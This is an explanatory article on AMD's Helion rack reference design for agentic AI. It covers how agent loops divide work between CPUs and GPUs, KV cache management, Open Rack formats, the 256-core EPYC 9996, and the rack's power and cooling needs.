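# AMD Helion: a rack reference design for agentic AI

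## What work do AI agents give to a data center?

AMD Helion is a design for racks of servers that run AI agents. The chip maker AMD announced it in October 2026 as a plan that other manufacturers can use to build their own products. An AI agent is a program that sends a task to a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running code or searching the web. It then sends the results to the model and repeats the process until the task is complete. The model usually runs on GPUs, while most of the actions run on CPUs. One version of Helion has only CPUs.

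### CPUs, GPUs, servers and racks

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose chip that runs operating systems and ordinary programs. Each of its cores runs its own stream of instructions, so a CPU with more cores can do more unrelated tasks at once. Many cores can also switch between two streams, or threads, to spend less time idle. The CPU sits in a socket on the server's main circuit board, and larger boards have two sockets. Supermicro's *SYS-822GS-NB3RT*, for example, is a two-socket server that takes Intel CPUs with up to 86 cores and 172 threads each.

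A GPU (graphics processing unit) does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at a time. This suits a language model, which consists mostly of very large multiplications, much better than it suits a compiler or a database. A GPU also has its own fast memory, separate from the CPU's main memory.

A server is a complete computer in a flat case. A rack is the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, along with the network switches and power equipment they share. NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, is a single server with eight GPUs, two CPUs and 2 terabytes of main memory. It is 17.4 inches high and draws 14.5 kilowatts.

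### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that fails its test. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle that follows in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. The agent program puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's request. This is light work for a CPU, and the GPU has nothing to do for this task yet.
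2. The prompt goes to a GPU server, where software cuts it into tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt together, a phase that engineers call prefill. The GPU's speed at arithmetic sets the pace here.
3. The GPU produces the model's reply one token at a time, which engineers call decoding. Each new token means reading through the model's parameters in memory again, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic. The reply might be a few lines of reasoning and then a tool call, a structured request to run the failing test. The CPU that will run the test has to wait, because, as *SPORK* (2026) explains, the agent cannot send out a tool call before the model has finished writing it.
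4. The agent program reads the tool call, checks that its rules allow the command, and passes it to a sandbox. This is an isolated environment, often a container, where code can run without reaching the rest of the machine. If there is no sandbox yet, a CPU has to start one. That can be slow. In the coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) traced, starting the container and the agent took up more of the task than all the tool calls together.
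5. The test runs on the CPU, and now the GPU has nothing to do for this agent. Test runs are heavy on both CPU and memory, according to *AgentCgroup*, while looking through files or using the version-control program Git costs little.
6. The agent program adds the test's output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The GPU processes the new part, and the model writes its next tool call, perhaps an edit to the faulty function. The cycle continues from step 4.

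It ends when the model writes a message to the developer instead of making another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

Each wait in these steps holds up only one agent. A GPU server normally serves many agents, so while one runs its tests, the GPU can work on requests from the others. A CPU can likewise run many sandboxes at once. An operator with enough agents can therefore keep both kinds of chip busy, but the server then needs room for every agent's unfinished conversation.

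### What happens to the KV cache while a tool runs

An agent's prompt grows at each step, and the agent sends the whole prompt each time. *TripleKV* (Jaiswal, Franke et al., 2026) studied agents whose prompts could reach 100,000 tokens, although a typical step added only 1,000 to 2,500. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 100,000 tokens, but a server that reprocessed the whole prompt at every step would process about 2.5 million.

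Servers avoid this with a KV cache. For each token, the model computes keys and values, which are sets of numbers it needs again whenever it processes later tokens. The server stores them, so at the next step it computes keys and values only for the new text. This works only if the new prompt begins with the old one, unchanged. Bolin mentions an early bug in which Codex did not list its tools in a consistent order. The changed order alone made the server miss its cache and repeat the work.

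Keys and values take up far more space than the text they come from. Jaiswal and colleagues report 96 KiB per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, so a context of 50,000 tokens fills 4.6 GiB. Their GPU, an NVIDIA H100 NVL, had roughly 32 GiB to spare after loading the model, enough for about six such contexts. With 20 agents at work, the caches came to 127 GiB. Contexts in everyday use can be even longer. In *Idleness is Relative*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed recorded sessions of Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and found median context lengths between 98,000 and 124,000 tokens.

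When an agent calls a tool, several gigabytes of its cached data sit unused in scarce GPU memory until the tool finishes. The server can leave the cache there so the agent resumes without delay, but requests from other agents may then have to queue for space.

The server can also move the cache to its main memory or a solid-state drive and load it back later. Fetching a 5 GiB context from the drive takes 1 to 2.5 seconds, according to Jaiswal and colleagues. Or the server can discard the cache and run prefill over the entire prompt when the agent returns. Discarding needs no storage, but the GPU has to repeat work it has already done. Xia and colleagues write that for long contexts, loading from main memory is several times faster than recomputing, because transfer time grows in proportion to the context's length while prefill time grows with its square.

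The best choice depends on how long the tool will run, which isn't known in advance. The same shell tool might return in a fraction of a second or run a test suite for minutes. In the sessions that Xia and colleagues examined, between 44% and 72% of the pauses lasted two seconds or less, but the longer pauses made up 99% of the total waiting time. Some of those were pauses for a person to answer, so the waiting time is not a measure of CPU work. Moving the cache out and back can take longer than a very short call.

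Researchers have tried different solutions. Xia and colleagues rank agents by the share of recent time they spent in tool calls, and keep the caches of the busiest ones in GPU memory. Jaiswal and colleagues predict when each tool call will finish and copy the cache from the drive to main memory shortly beforehand. In their tests, this cut the share of requests that waited for the drive from 45–76% to under 10%.

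How much an operator gains from moving caches seems to depend heavily on the hardware. *EfficientAgent* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran one coding workload on several deployments and found that moving caches to main memory sped up one, slowed down another and made no difference to a third. It helped where the GPU was slow relative to its connection with main memory, and where main memory could hold all the agents' reusable contexts at once.

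CPU delays therefore affect the GPUs, even on a server whose GPUs always have requests to process. If a test suite takes two minutes instead of one because the CPU is overloaded, the agent's cache occupies memory for an extra minute, or the GPU has to rebuild it.

### From host CPUs to racks of their own

GPU servers have always contained CPUs. Signal65's *Improving AI Inference with AMD EPYC Host CPUs* defines the host CPU as the CPU inside a GPU server that handles requests, schedules work and moves data between the application and the GPUs. The host CPU also prepares data and groups requests into batches, according to AMD's *Why Your Host CPU Matters More Than You Think*.

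A chatbot needs little CPU work beyond that. A question comes in, the model answers, and the server sends the answer back. According to AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), systems in the chatbot period usually had one CPU for every four to eight GPUs. The DGX B300, with two CPUs for eight GPUs, falls within that range. Some newer systems have more CPUs per GPU. NVIDIA's DGX GB300, in which a whole rack works as one system, has 36 CPUs with a total of 2,592 cores for its 72 GPUs.

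A host CPU can also run an agent's tools. The experiments in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) ran the tools on a single machine's CPU and the model on its GPU. This is probably the simplest arrangement for one developer or a small office.

Running sandboxes on the host CPU becomes awkward at a larger scale because a GPU server has a fixed number of CPU cores per GPU, while the number of cores the sandboxes need depends on how many agents are running and what they run. An agent that mostly reads files needs very little CPU time, but one that repeatedly compiles and tests a large program may keep many cores busy. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that tool work on CPUs can take a significant part of the total time. The sandboxes also compete for cores with the software that feeds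 the GPUs.

The sandbox doesn't have to be in the same machine as the GPU, or even in the same building. Codex CLI, the version of Codex that Bolin describes, runs its commands on the developer's computer and reaches the model over the internet. The two exchange mostly text. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is less than a megabyte, while its KV cache, at 96 KiB per token, would fill about 9 GiB. The cache can stay with the GPU server while the text crosses the network. Bolin writes that running the model generally costs much more than the network traffic.

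When a company hosts agents for its staff or customers, the sandboxes move from people's laptops to a data center, which then needs cores to run them. AMD proposes using separate machines for this work. In describing its 2026 server processors, AMD distinguishes the host CPU, which feeds GPUs, from the sandbox CPU, which runs agents and the code they produce. Ordinary servers still run the databases and business applications that agents use.

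AMD argues that operators should add whole racks of CPU servers next to their GPU racks, and that putting a few more CPUs into each GPU server will not be enough. AMD sells the processors for those racks, so it has a financial interest in this argument. Kanishka Chauhan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that CPUs already handle much of the coordination around a model and that AMD's approach reflects this existing division of labor (Thomas, 2026, *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*).

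### Reference designs and the Open Compute Project

A reference design is a technical plan published for others to copy and adapt. Chip makers publish many of them. The plan saves a manufacturer engineering time and makes the manufacturer more likely to choose the chips it is designed around.

A reference design for a rack has to cover what all the equipment shares, such as the shelf width, power supply, cooling and network. The manufacturer fills in the rest. *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026) describes Helion as AMD processors in a rack that follows shared industry specifications. AMD's partners choose the mix of CPUs and GPUs to suit a customer's workload, power supply and budget, and they can cool the rack with air or liquid. A customer cannot order the reference design itself, because a manufacturer first has to make these choices, then build, test and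 support a product.

The shared specifications come from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry organization through which companies share designs for data center equipment. It began in 2011, when Facebook published the plans for its data center in Prineville, Oregon. More than 400 companies now belong to it, including competing cloud operators, server makers and chip makers. A common specification lets an operator buy a rack from one supplier and servers from another and expect them to fit. OCP's Open Rack standard, for instance, sets equipment width at 21 inches instead of the usual 19.

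The Open Compute Project (OCP) requires each contribution to satisfy at least three of its five principles, which are efficiency, impact, openness, scalability and sustainability. Facebook's *ELI5 Open Compute Project Advancing Hardware Technologies Through Open Source* (2021) says that OCP also turned away any specification without a viable route to market, such as a supplier who could be ready within 120 days, because it did not want to collect designs that existed only on paper. A manufacturer can earn OCP recognition for a product that complies with an approved specification and still keep its own design files private. When AMD announced Helion, it had not yet contributed the specification to OCP, though Gibson reports that it plans to.

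## What is Helion, and how does it differ from Helios?

AMD announced Helion on 12 October 2026 at the OCP Global Summit, the Open Compute Project's yearly conference, in San Jose, California, with a press release titled *Introducing AMD Helion: Agentic AI Compute at Rack Scale*. Vincent (2026) writes in *OCP 2026* that AMD, Meta, Arm, Broadcom and NVIDIA all described large changes to AI data centers, with CPU-heavy agent work among the themes.

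In the opening keynote, Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, presented AMD's whole range, from systems for a single enterprise to installations that draw a gigawatt. Schroth (2026) reports in *AMD’s Helion Rack Packs 32,768 Zen 6 Cores* that Su also showed the first processor in AMD's EPYC server line to use LPDDR, a low-power memory common in phones and thin laptops. Gibson quotes Su as expecting "a lot of accelerators" and a mix of CPUs, GPUs and purpose-built chips, so Schroth's joke that AMD stopped talking about GPUs for an entire keynote seems to be an exaggeration.

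### AMD's aims

Dan McNamara, who runs AMD's compute and enterprise AI business, said in the announcement that agentic AI "is not a single workload". Personal agents, business applications and code execution each need different amounts of computing, so Helion lets the manufacturer choose the ratio of CPUs to GPUs.

AMD also wants customers to get more from the power they have. A data center has a limited supply of electricity, so an operator who installs more GPUs than the agents can keep busy has less power left for CPUs. McNamara mentions efficient use of available power, but Gibson's report of the announcement contains no estimate of the saving.

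The other aim is to fit the data centers that customers already have. Helion allows for air cooling, which matters because many older buildings have no pipes to bring liquid to the racks. The racks can still need a lot of power. EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026) gives ratings of about 60 kilowatts for the air-cooled CPU rack and 120 for the liquid-cooled one. Sixty kilowatts is roughly what four of NVIDIA's DGX B300 servers draw. A company with the floor space for a full rack might therefore lack the electricity or cold air to run it, and would have to order a smaller configuration.

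AMD gave two examples of what manufacturers might build. The first is a CPU-only rack with up to 32,768 cores, which lets hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centers) run agents whose models are on GPUs elsewhere. The second is an all-in-one rack for enterprises that combines CPU servers with up to 16 Instinct MI350P GPUs. A token router in the rack sends each request to a model in the rack or in the cloud.

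### Helios, the GPU rack

Helios is the older and much less flexible design. Su introduced it in 2025 at Advancing AI, AMD's conference. According to the technology news site ITPro, she said that AMD had for the first time designed every part of a rack as one system, including the CPUs, GPUs, network cards and software. AMD first showed the rack publicly on 14 October 2025, in a static display at the OCP summit (AMD, 2025), and launched Helios as a product on 23 July 2026.

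A Helios rack holds 18 trays, which are flat servers that slide into the frame. Each tray has four GPUs and one CPU, for a total of 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs (Killian, 2026, *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*). The GPUs are AMD's Instinct MI455X. The CPUs are sixth-generation EPYC processors, code-named Venice, and the CPU-only Helion rack uses the same generation.

Helios puts so many GPUs in one rack so that they can work on the same model. The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so an operator spreads the parameters over several GPUs, which must then exchange intermediate results over very fast links for every token. Inside the rack, Helios uses UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, carried over Ethernet. Between racks, it uses Ethernet that follows the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's specifications. An operator can start with one rack and join many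 into a cluster for training.

AMD's launch description (2026) lists 31 terabytes of HBM4, a fast memory beside the GPU chip, or about 430 gigabytes per GPU. The peak speed is 2.9 exaflops (2.9 billion billion operations per second) with four-bit numbers and 1.4 exaflops with eight-bit numbers. The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026) associates the four-bit figure with inference and the eight-bit figure with training. Both speeds are theoretical maximums that real work seldom reaches.

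The memory is also useful for agents, because their KV caches must be stored between tool calls. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the cache for a 50,000-token context takes 4.6 GiB, so 31 terabytes would hold about 6,000 contexts of that size. The real number would be lower, since the model takes up part of the memory and a larger model may also store more for each token.

AMD estimates that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than NVIDIA's competing rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. AMD's engineers calculated this from estimated performance and projected hourly prices, not from a side-by-side test. They assumed requests with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, but Xia and colleagues found median contexts of around 100,000 tokens or more in coding agents. The advantage could be larger or smaller for those agents.

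Helios's production status is not entirely clear. At the July launch, AMD (2026) described Helios as "now in production", and Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reported that shipments would begin that quarter. The Next Web gives a slower schedule, with engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. The accounts would agree if AMD was counting small early batches as production.

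The buyers are companies that install such racks in large numbers. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described their plans at the launch. Oracle had already committed to 50,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *AMD embraces Meta-backed Open Rack Wide form factor* (2025). At 72 GPUs per rack, the order would fill almost 700 Helios racks.

### How the two designs divide the work

The CPUs in Helios serve mainly as hosts, each supplying data to four GPUs. According to Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale*, the largest Venice processors have 256 cores, so the 18 in a Helios rack could provide at most 4,608. The CPU-only Helion rack has room for seven times as many cores.

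Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Thomas that the industry expects the number of accelerators per CPU to fall from 16 to 4 and eventually to 1. Helios already has four per CPU, and an operator could lower that ratio by placing CPU-only Helion racks next to Helios racks. The operator could then add more Helion racks as the agents' work grows, without changing the GPU trays. Killian writes that customers can use Helion alongside Helios or on its own.

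Helion and Helios overlap, though. AMD's Helios brochure (2026) lists agentic AI among the rack's uses, alongside training, fine-tuning and inference. An agent needs a model to call, and that model may well run on Helios. The all-in-one Helion rack also has GPUs, so it can run models itself. EconoTimes assigns agent work to Helion and the training and inference of large models to Helios. That division fits the CPU-only Helion rack well, but not the all-in-one rack.

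The table compares the designs as AMD and the trade press describe them.

| | Helion | Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Rack format | Open Rack, probably version 3 | Open Rack Wide |
| Width | 21 inches inside, about 24 outside | 48 inches outside |
| Chips | Only CPUs, with up to 32,768 cores, or CPUs and up to 16 MI350P GPUs | 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 Venice CPUs |
| Task | Running agents' code and tools; the all-in-one rack also runs models | Training large models and running them for many users |
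| Intended buyer | Hyperscalers for the CPU-only rack, enterprises for the all-in-one rack | AI developers and cloud companies with very large data centers |

### Open Rack and Open Rack Wide

Open Rack has more room inside than a traditional rack but takes up hardly any more floor space. Killian gives its outside width as roughly 24 inches, a common width for cabinets that hold 19-inch equipment, so a Helion rack can stand in a row planned for ordinary cabinets. A company's existing 19-inch servers would need adapters to fit inside it, though. Servers in a traditional rack also usually have their own power supplies and cords, whereas Open Rack version 3 uses shared power supplies that feed a metal bar at the back of the rack. Each server connects to the bar when a technician pushes it in.

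Open Rack Wide is twice as wide, at 48 inches outside. Meta introduced it at the 2025 summit, on the day AMD first showed Helios. AMD (2025) says the format addresses the power, cooling and servicing needs of new AI systems. According to the technology news site The Stack, it is part of a larger set of Meta guidelines that also cover the building's power and cooling, rack structure and the collection of operating data. Helios needs liquid cooling, and its hoses have quick-disconnect fittings so that a technician can remove a tray without draining the loop. The wider rack leaves more room for the hoses, the cables and the technician's hands.

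Killian points out that NVIDIA's NVL72 systems also house 72 GPUs but use the narrower Open Rack format. AMD and Meta chose a double-width rack, which takes up the space of two standard racks, to make power delivery, cooling and repair easier. That tradeoff would make little sense for Helion, because its CPU-only rack has no GPUs to link together and its all-in-one rack has at most 16. Enterprises may also struggle to fit a 48-inch rack in a room laid out for 24-inch cabinets.

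Reports disagree about which version of Open Rack Helion follows. *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, describes a 44 OU version 3 rack (ORv3). An OU, or open unit, is 48 millimeters, so the rack has about 2.1 meters of vertical space for equipment. Killian also names version 3. But Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers*, published the same day, describes the design as based on version 4 (ORv4).

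Version 3 is more likely to be right. ServerNews and Killian both reproduce slides from AMD, and Killian's include one with Helion's general specifications. ServerNews also gives an exact height, which probably came from AMD. Gibson's account of the press release mentions only a design based on OCP specifications, so it doesn't show which version is right. AMD may also intend to support both versions.

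The answer doesn't affect the comparison with Helios, because Tom's Hardware also describes a 21-inch rack. It would matter to a buyer, who needs to know whether the servers and power equipment on order will fit the frame.

### What "open" means here

AMD calls Helion an open blueprint. The word applies to the rack and the software, but not to the chips.

Any company can already build to the Open Rack standard. AMD's contribution would be the Helion specification, which presumably sets out how the servers, switches, power and cooling fit together in such a rack. AMD says it will give the specification to OCP so that others can adopt it and develop it further. Manufacturers could then work from a public document instead of whatever AMD shares with its partners, and OCP and its members could propose changes.

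As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public announcement that AMD has contributed the specification. Gibson and ServerNews both report the contribution as a plan, without a date. AMD did give a date of November 2026 for the racks themselves, so manufacturers may well have finished their first products before outsiders could read the specification. Until AMD publishes it, nobody outside the partner companies can check whether it describes a complete rack in enough detail to build one, or only the dimensions and connections that the parts must share.

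AMD says that Helion supports open software. For the CPU servers, this would include Linux and the many free tools that agents already use. For its GPUs, AMD offers ROCm, a collection of programs and libraries that lets AI software run on them. AMD publishes most of ROCm's source code, so customers can inspect and change that part, but it is still written for AMD's GPUs.

An operator can put Intel or NVIDIA servers in an Open Rack, but Helion as AMD defines it runs on AMD's own EPYC and Instinct chips. A buyer can choose among several rack manufacturers but has only one supplier for the main chips. TechRadar raised a related doubt about Helios in 2025, calling the industry neutrality of AMD's approach uncertain.

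Su argues for data centers that mix equipment from different suppliers. "It's not one company has all the best parts," she said, in remarks about Helios that Gibson quotes. AMD has a commercial reason to favor this view, because an operator with NVIDIA GPUs can still buy AMD's CPU racks to run the agents. Fierce Network reports that AMD expects the market for server CPUs to exceed $200 billion a year by 2030, with agents as a major cause of the growth.

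## How does the CPU-only rack reach 32,768 cores?

The CPU-only rack has 128 processors with 256 cores each, for a total of 32,768 cores. Tom's Hardware identifies the processor as the EPYC 9996, the largest in AMD's Venice generation. Each core can run two threads, so a full rack can run 65,536 threads at once.

The rack consists of many nodes, which are servers that each run their own operating system. A Venice node has one or two processors, so the rack would have 128 nodes with one processor each or 64 with two. An ordinary program can use only the cores of the node it runs on, at most 512, so the operator needs scheduling software to spread work across the rack. Dividing the cores this way suits agents well because their sandboxes are mostly small and independent of each other.

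### Fitting 128 processors into a rack

AMD and its partners do not appear to have published the layout of the trays, but it must be much denser than a stack of ordinary servers. Dell's PowerEdge R9825, a server for the largest Venice processors, holds two of them in a case 3U (about 13 centimeters) high, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026). A stack as tall as Helion's 44 OU would hold 15 such servers, with 30 processors and 7,680 cores in total.

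Manufacturers can fit more processors in a rack by putting several nodes on one tray. AMD describes a Supermicro rack with 42 trays of four processors and a Gigabyte rack with 24 trays of eight in a footnote to its brochure for the new processors. Helion would need 32 trays with four processors each, or 16 with eight. If a four-processor tray takes up one OU, 32 of them leave 12 OU for network switches and power supplies. This layout is a guess based on AMD's other examples, and manufacturers may well choose different ones.

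The table compares Helion with those two racks and with a Supermicro rack that uses Turin, AMD's previous generation of server processors. AMD estimated the power figures for the other three racks, and Helion's comes from EconoTimes.

| Rack | Processors | Cores | Power | Power per processor | Cores per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion, CPU-only, liquid-cooled | 128 | 32,768 | about 120 kW | about 940 W | 273 |
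| Supermicro, Venice | 168 | 43,008 | 137 kW | 818 W | 313 |
| Gigabyte, Venice | 192 | 49,152 | 269 kW | 1,403 W | 182 |
| Supermicro, Turin | 192 | 36,864 | 144 kW | 750 W | 256 |

AMD's footnote lists 144 processors for the Supermicro Venice rack, but 42 trays of four make 168, and only 168 matches the core total.

AMD has described denser racks than Helion. Even the Supermicro rack with the older processors has 4,096 more cores. Four months before Helion, AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) projected more than 36,000 Venice cores in a liquid-cooled rack.

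AMD hasn't explained why its example stops at 32,768 cores. Power is probably part of the reason, since the Gigabyte rack has 50% more cores than Helion but draws more than twice as much electricity. A design meant for many manufacturers and buildings also has to leave room for equipment AMD cannot predict.

### The EPYC 9996

AMD launched Venice together with Helios on 23 July (AMD, 2026). According to NAND Research (2026), Venice is the first x86 server processor in volume production on the 2-nanometer process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures AMD's chips. AMD's and Intel's server processors share the x86 instruction set, so most existing server software runs on Venice without changes. "2-nanometer" names a manufacturing generation and does not measure any part of the chip.

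The processor combines several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. According to XPU.pub, it has eight compute dies, each with 32 cores and 128 megabytes of level 3 cache, a fast memory close to the cores. That makes 256 cores and a gigabyte of cache in total, or 4 megabytes of cache per core.

The cores are a compact type called Zen 6c. AMD also makes Venice processors with standard Zen 6 cores, which can run faster but take up more room. StorageReview says those processors have up to 96 cores and reach up to 5 gigahertz. AMD lists the 9996 with a base clock of 2.55 gigahertz and a maximum of 4.1. A processor reaches its maximum clock only when it has power to spare, so a 9996 with all its cores busy will probably run closer to its base clock.

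StorageReview describes the code that coordinates agents and runs their tools as "branch-heavy and stall-prone". A branch is a point where a program takes one of two paths, and a stall is a wait, often for data from memory. A faster clock does little for a waiting core, but a second thread can use the idle time. This favors many modest cores over a few fast ones.

A test that runs as one thread cannot use the other 255 cores of the EPYC 9996, so it finishes sooner on a processor with faster cores. The 96-core EPYC 9686F has a base clock of 3.4 gigahertz, a third higher than that of the 9996, according to specifications published by Tom's Hardware. The 9996 should still complete more tests per hour in total. However, a slower test can also waste GPU time, because the agent's KV cache sits idle until the test finishes. AMD's comparisons of whole CPU racks count only work on the CPUs, so it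 is unclear how much GPU time would be wasted.

Agents also run code that nobody has checked, often next to other customers' code. Venice supports Secure Encrypted Virtualization, AMD's technology for encrypting each virtual machine's memory. An operator who runs each sandbox in its own virtual machine can use it to protect the sandbox's contents, but it doesn't stop an agent from doing damage inside its own sandbox.

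AMD's list price for the 9996 is $14,904 per processor in orders of 1,000. At that price, the processors for one full rack cost about $1.9 million, excluding memory, networking and the rack. Large buyers usually negotiate discounts.

### Memory for each core

A Venice processor of this size has 16 memory channels, each a separate path to the memory modules. Ordinary modules make up to 8 billion transfers a second on each channel, with 8 bytes per transfer, so one channel carries up to 64 gigabytes a second and all 16 carry up to 1,024. MRDIMMs, a faster type of module, make 12.8 billion transfers a second, which raises the total to 1,638 gigabytes a second.

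Each of the 256 cores gets 4 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth with ordinary modules and 6.4 with MRDIMMs. The largest Turin processor has 614 gigabytes a second for 192 cores, or 3.2 each, so AMD has increased memory bandwidth by a larger factor than the number of cores. The benefit of the faster modules varies a lot between programs. StorageReview reports that in AMD's tests, MRDIMMs sped up a weather model by 29% and a molecular simulation by 11%. Both programs have heavy memory traffic, and file searches or small test runs might gain less.

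AMD does not appear to have stated how much memory a Helion rack contains. If a manufacturer installs one 64-gigabyte module on each channel, every processor has 1,024 gigabytes, or 4 gigabytes per core, and the whole rack has about 131 terabytes. With 128-gigabyte modules, these figures double to 8 gigabytes per core and about 262 terabytes per rack. By comparison, the host CPU in a Helios tray has a terabyte of memory for 96 cores, or nearly 11 gigabytes per core.

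A rack running agents could easily run out of memory before it runs out of cores. An agent that is waiting for the model needs almost no CPU time, but its sandbox usually stays in memory, along with any programs it has started. If the average agent spends half its time waiting, an operator could run two agents per core. At 4 gigabytes per core, each agent would then have less than 2 gigabytes, because the operating system also uses some memory. This is plenty for searching and editing files, but compiling a large program can take much more.

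### AMD's performance claims

AMD's main speed figure for the 9996 is a score on SPECrate 2017 Integer, a standard test that runs many copies of a set of ordinary programs, including a compiler, and measures how much work the server completes. AMD estimates a score of 4,900 for a server with two 9996 processors, but describes this figure as preliminary and subject to change. The best published score for a server with two of the largest Turin processors is 3,240, from a completed test. Venice would be 51% faster than Turin, with 33% more cores and a 20% higher power rating.

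AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) extends such results to whole racks. AMD estimated the power of a two-processor server, calculated how many would fit within 100 kilowatts and multiplied that number by the speed of one server. It did this for six tests: SPECrate, a Java business application, a web server, two in-memory data stores and a relational database. On average, AMD projected the Venice rack to be 3.3 times as fast as a rack of NVIDIA's Vera processors and about 1.4 times as fast as a Turin rack.

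These are projections, and the comparison with Vera is the weakest. AMD multiplied its results for Grace, NVIDIA's earlier processor, by 1.63, a factor from another publication's tests of Vera. Tom's Hardware noted that AMD had not tested all the deployments it compared.

The gain over Turin is smaller in AMD's later numbers. In the June model, the Venice rack beat the Turin rack by 50% on SPECrate. The scores AMD gave in July, 4,900 for Venice and 3,240 for Turin, imply a lead of only about 26% if the power estimates for the servers stay the same. AMD may have used a lower Turin score in June. Because a Venice server needs about a fifth more power than a Turin server, Venice provides only 12% more cores within 100 kilowatts, by AMD's figures. An operator who is limited by electricity and already has Turin servers would therefore gain much less from the 9996 than its core count suggests.

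None of the six tests runs an agent. AMD says they represent the services around agents, such as databases and web servers, and do not model a complete agent system. StorageReview notes that no standard test for agents exists, so AMD uses thread count as a proxy in its claims about agents per watt.

AMD's brochure also advertises more than 40,000 agents in a single rack, and a footnote refers to the 43,008-core Supermicro configuration. This looks like one agent per core. At that ratio, a full Helion rack would run 32,768 agents. The real number could be several times higher if the agents mostly wait for a model to respond, or far lower if they spend their time compiling software.

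### Does 120 kilowatts make sense?

AMD gives the 9996 a default power of 600 watts for all the dies in the package. The 128 processors would therefore draw 76.8 kilowatts, not counting the memory, network, cooling equipment and power-supply losses.

*32,768 cores and 74 petaflops* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out in October that AMD's slides for Helion left out power and cooling figures. The ratings of about 120 kilowatts with liquid cooling and 60 with air come from EconoTimes, which published them a month later without naming its source. AMD and the manufacturers do not seem to have confirmed them publicly. Figures for similar hardware give some idea of whether they are plausible.

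Dividing 120 kilowatts by 128 processors gives about 940 watts for each processor and its share of everything else in the rack. A 600-watt processor leaves about 340 watts for the rest.

StorageReview ran a Dell server with two 500-watt Turin processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory for 110 days, calculating digits of pi with every core busy. The server drew about 1,600 watts on average, or 800 per processor. Replacing the processors with 600-watt models would raise that to roughly 900, just within Helion's 940. AMD's estimate for the Gigabyte rack is much higher, at 1,403 watts per processor. At that rate, 128 processors would need 180 kilowatts.

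The rack would have more power to spare with the EPYC 9956, which StorageReview describes as a 400-watt processor with the same 256 cores. For the Supermicro Venice rack, AMD assumes a 400-watt processor and estimates 818 watts for each one, including memory and losses. At that rate, 128 processors would need about 105 kilowatts. A manufacturer could reach 32,768 cores with either model. The 9956 would presumably run more slowly when all its cores are busy, so two racks with the same number of cores could differ noticeably in speed.

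According to StorageReview, Venice can also share one power budget with its memory modules. More of the power goes to the modules when a program is waiting for memory, and to the cores when it is calculating. An operator can use this to get more work from the same amount of power, or to fit in more nodes.

The air-cooled rack almost certainly cannot run all 128 processors at normal power. With 60 kilowatts, each would have about 470 watts, which is less than a 9996 alone needs. A 9956 would leave only 70 watts for its memory and everything else. At 940 watts per processor, 60 kilowatts supports about 64 processors, or 16,384 cores. At the lower consumption AMD estimates for the Supermicro rack, it would support 73 processors, or about 18,700 cores. Both totals are estimates based on the reported power rating, not AMD specifications. They suggest that a customer will need liquid cooling to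 get the advertised 32,768 cores in one rack, and should expect roughly half as many with air cooling.

### What the building has to supply

Racks in ordinary enterprise data centers often have only 5 to 15 kilowatts available. At 940 watts per processor, a 10-kilowatt supply could run ten processors, or 2,560 cores, about a thirteenth of the advertised 32,768. The full air-cooled rack would use as much power as four to twelve ordinary racks, and the liquid-cooled rack would use twice that.

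Spreading the servers over more racks makes cooling easier because the heat is less concentrated, but it doesn't reduce the total power they need. A building with 60 kilowatts left can run about 64 processors, whether they are in one rack or six.

Removing 60 kilowatts of heat from one cabinet with air is hard. If the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius as it passes through, the fans have to move about 3.3 cubic meters every second. The room's cooling system must deliver that much cold air to one spot and carry the hot air away before it mixes with the cold supply for neighboring racks.

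Water carries far more heat than the same volume of air. ServeTheHome reports that a Helios rack needs a coolant flow of 385 liters per minute to remove up to 245 kilowatts. At the same ratio, a 120-kilowatt Helion rack would need about 190 liters per minute if the liquid absorbs all the heat. This is about half the flow a Helios rack needs, but the building still needs pipes, pumps and a way to release the heat outdoors.

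The current is also large. Helios distributes power through a metal bar at 50 volts. If Helion's bar runs at a similar voltage, it must carry about 2,400 amperes to deliver 120 kilowatts, so the bar and its connectors have to be heavy enough not to overheat. An existing Open Rack cabinet therefore may not support a full set of Helion trays, even if they physically fit.

### The 102.4-terabit network

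ServerNews reports that the all-in-one rack has a network with a capacity of up to 102.4 terabits per second. AMD does not appear to have explained what this figure measures or whether the CPU-only rack has the same network.

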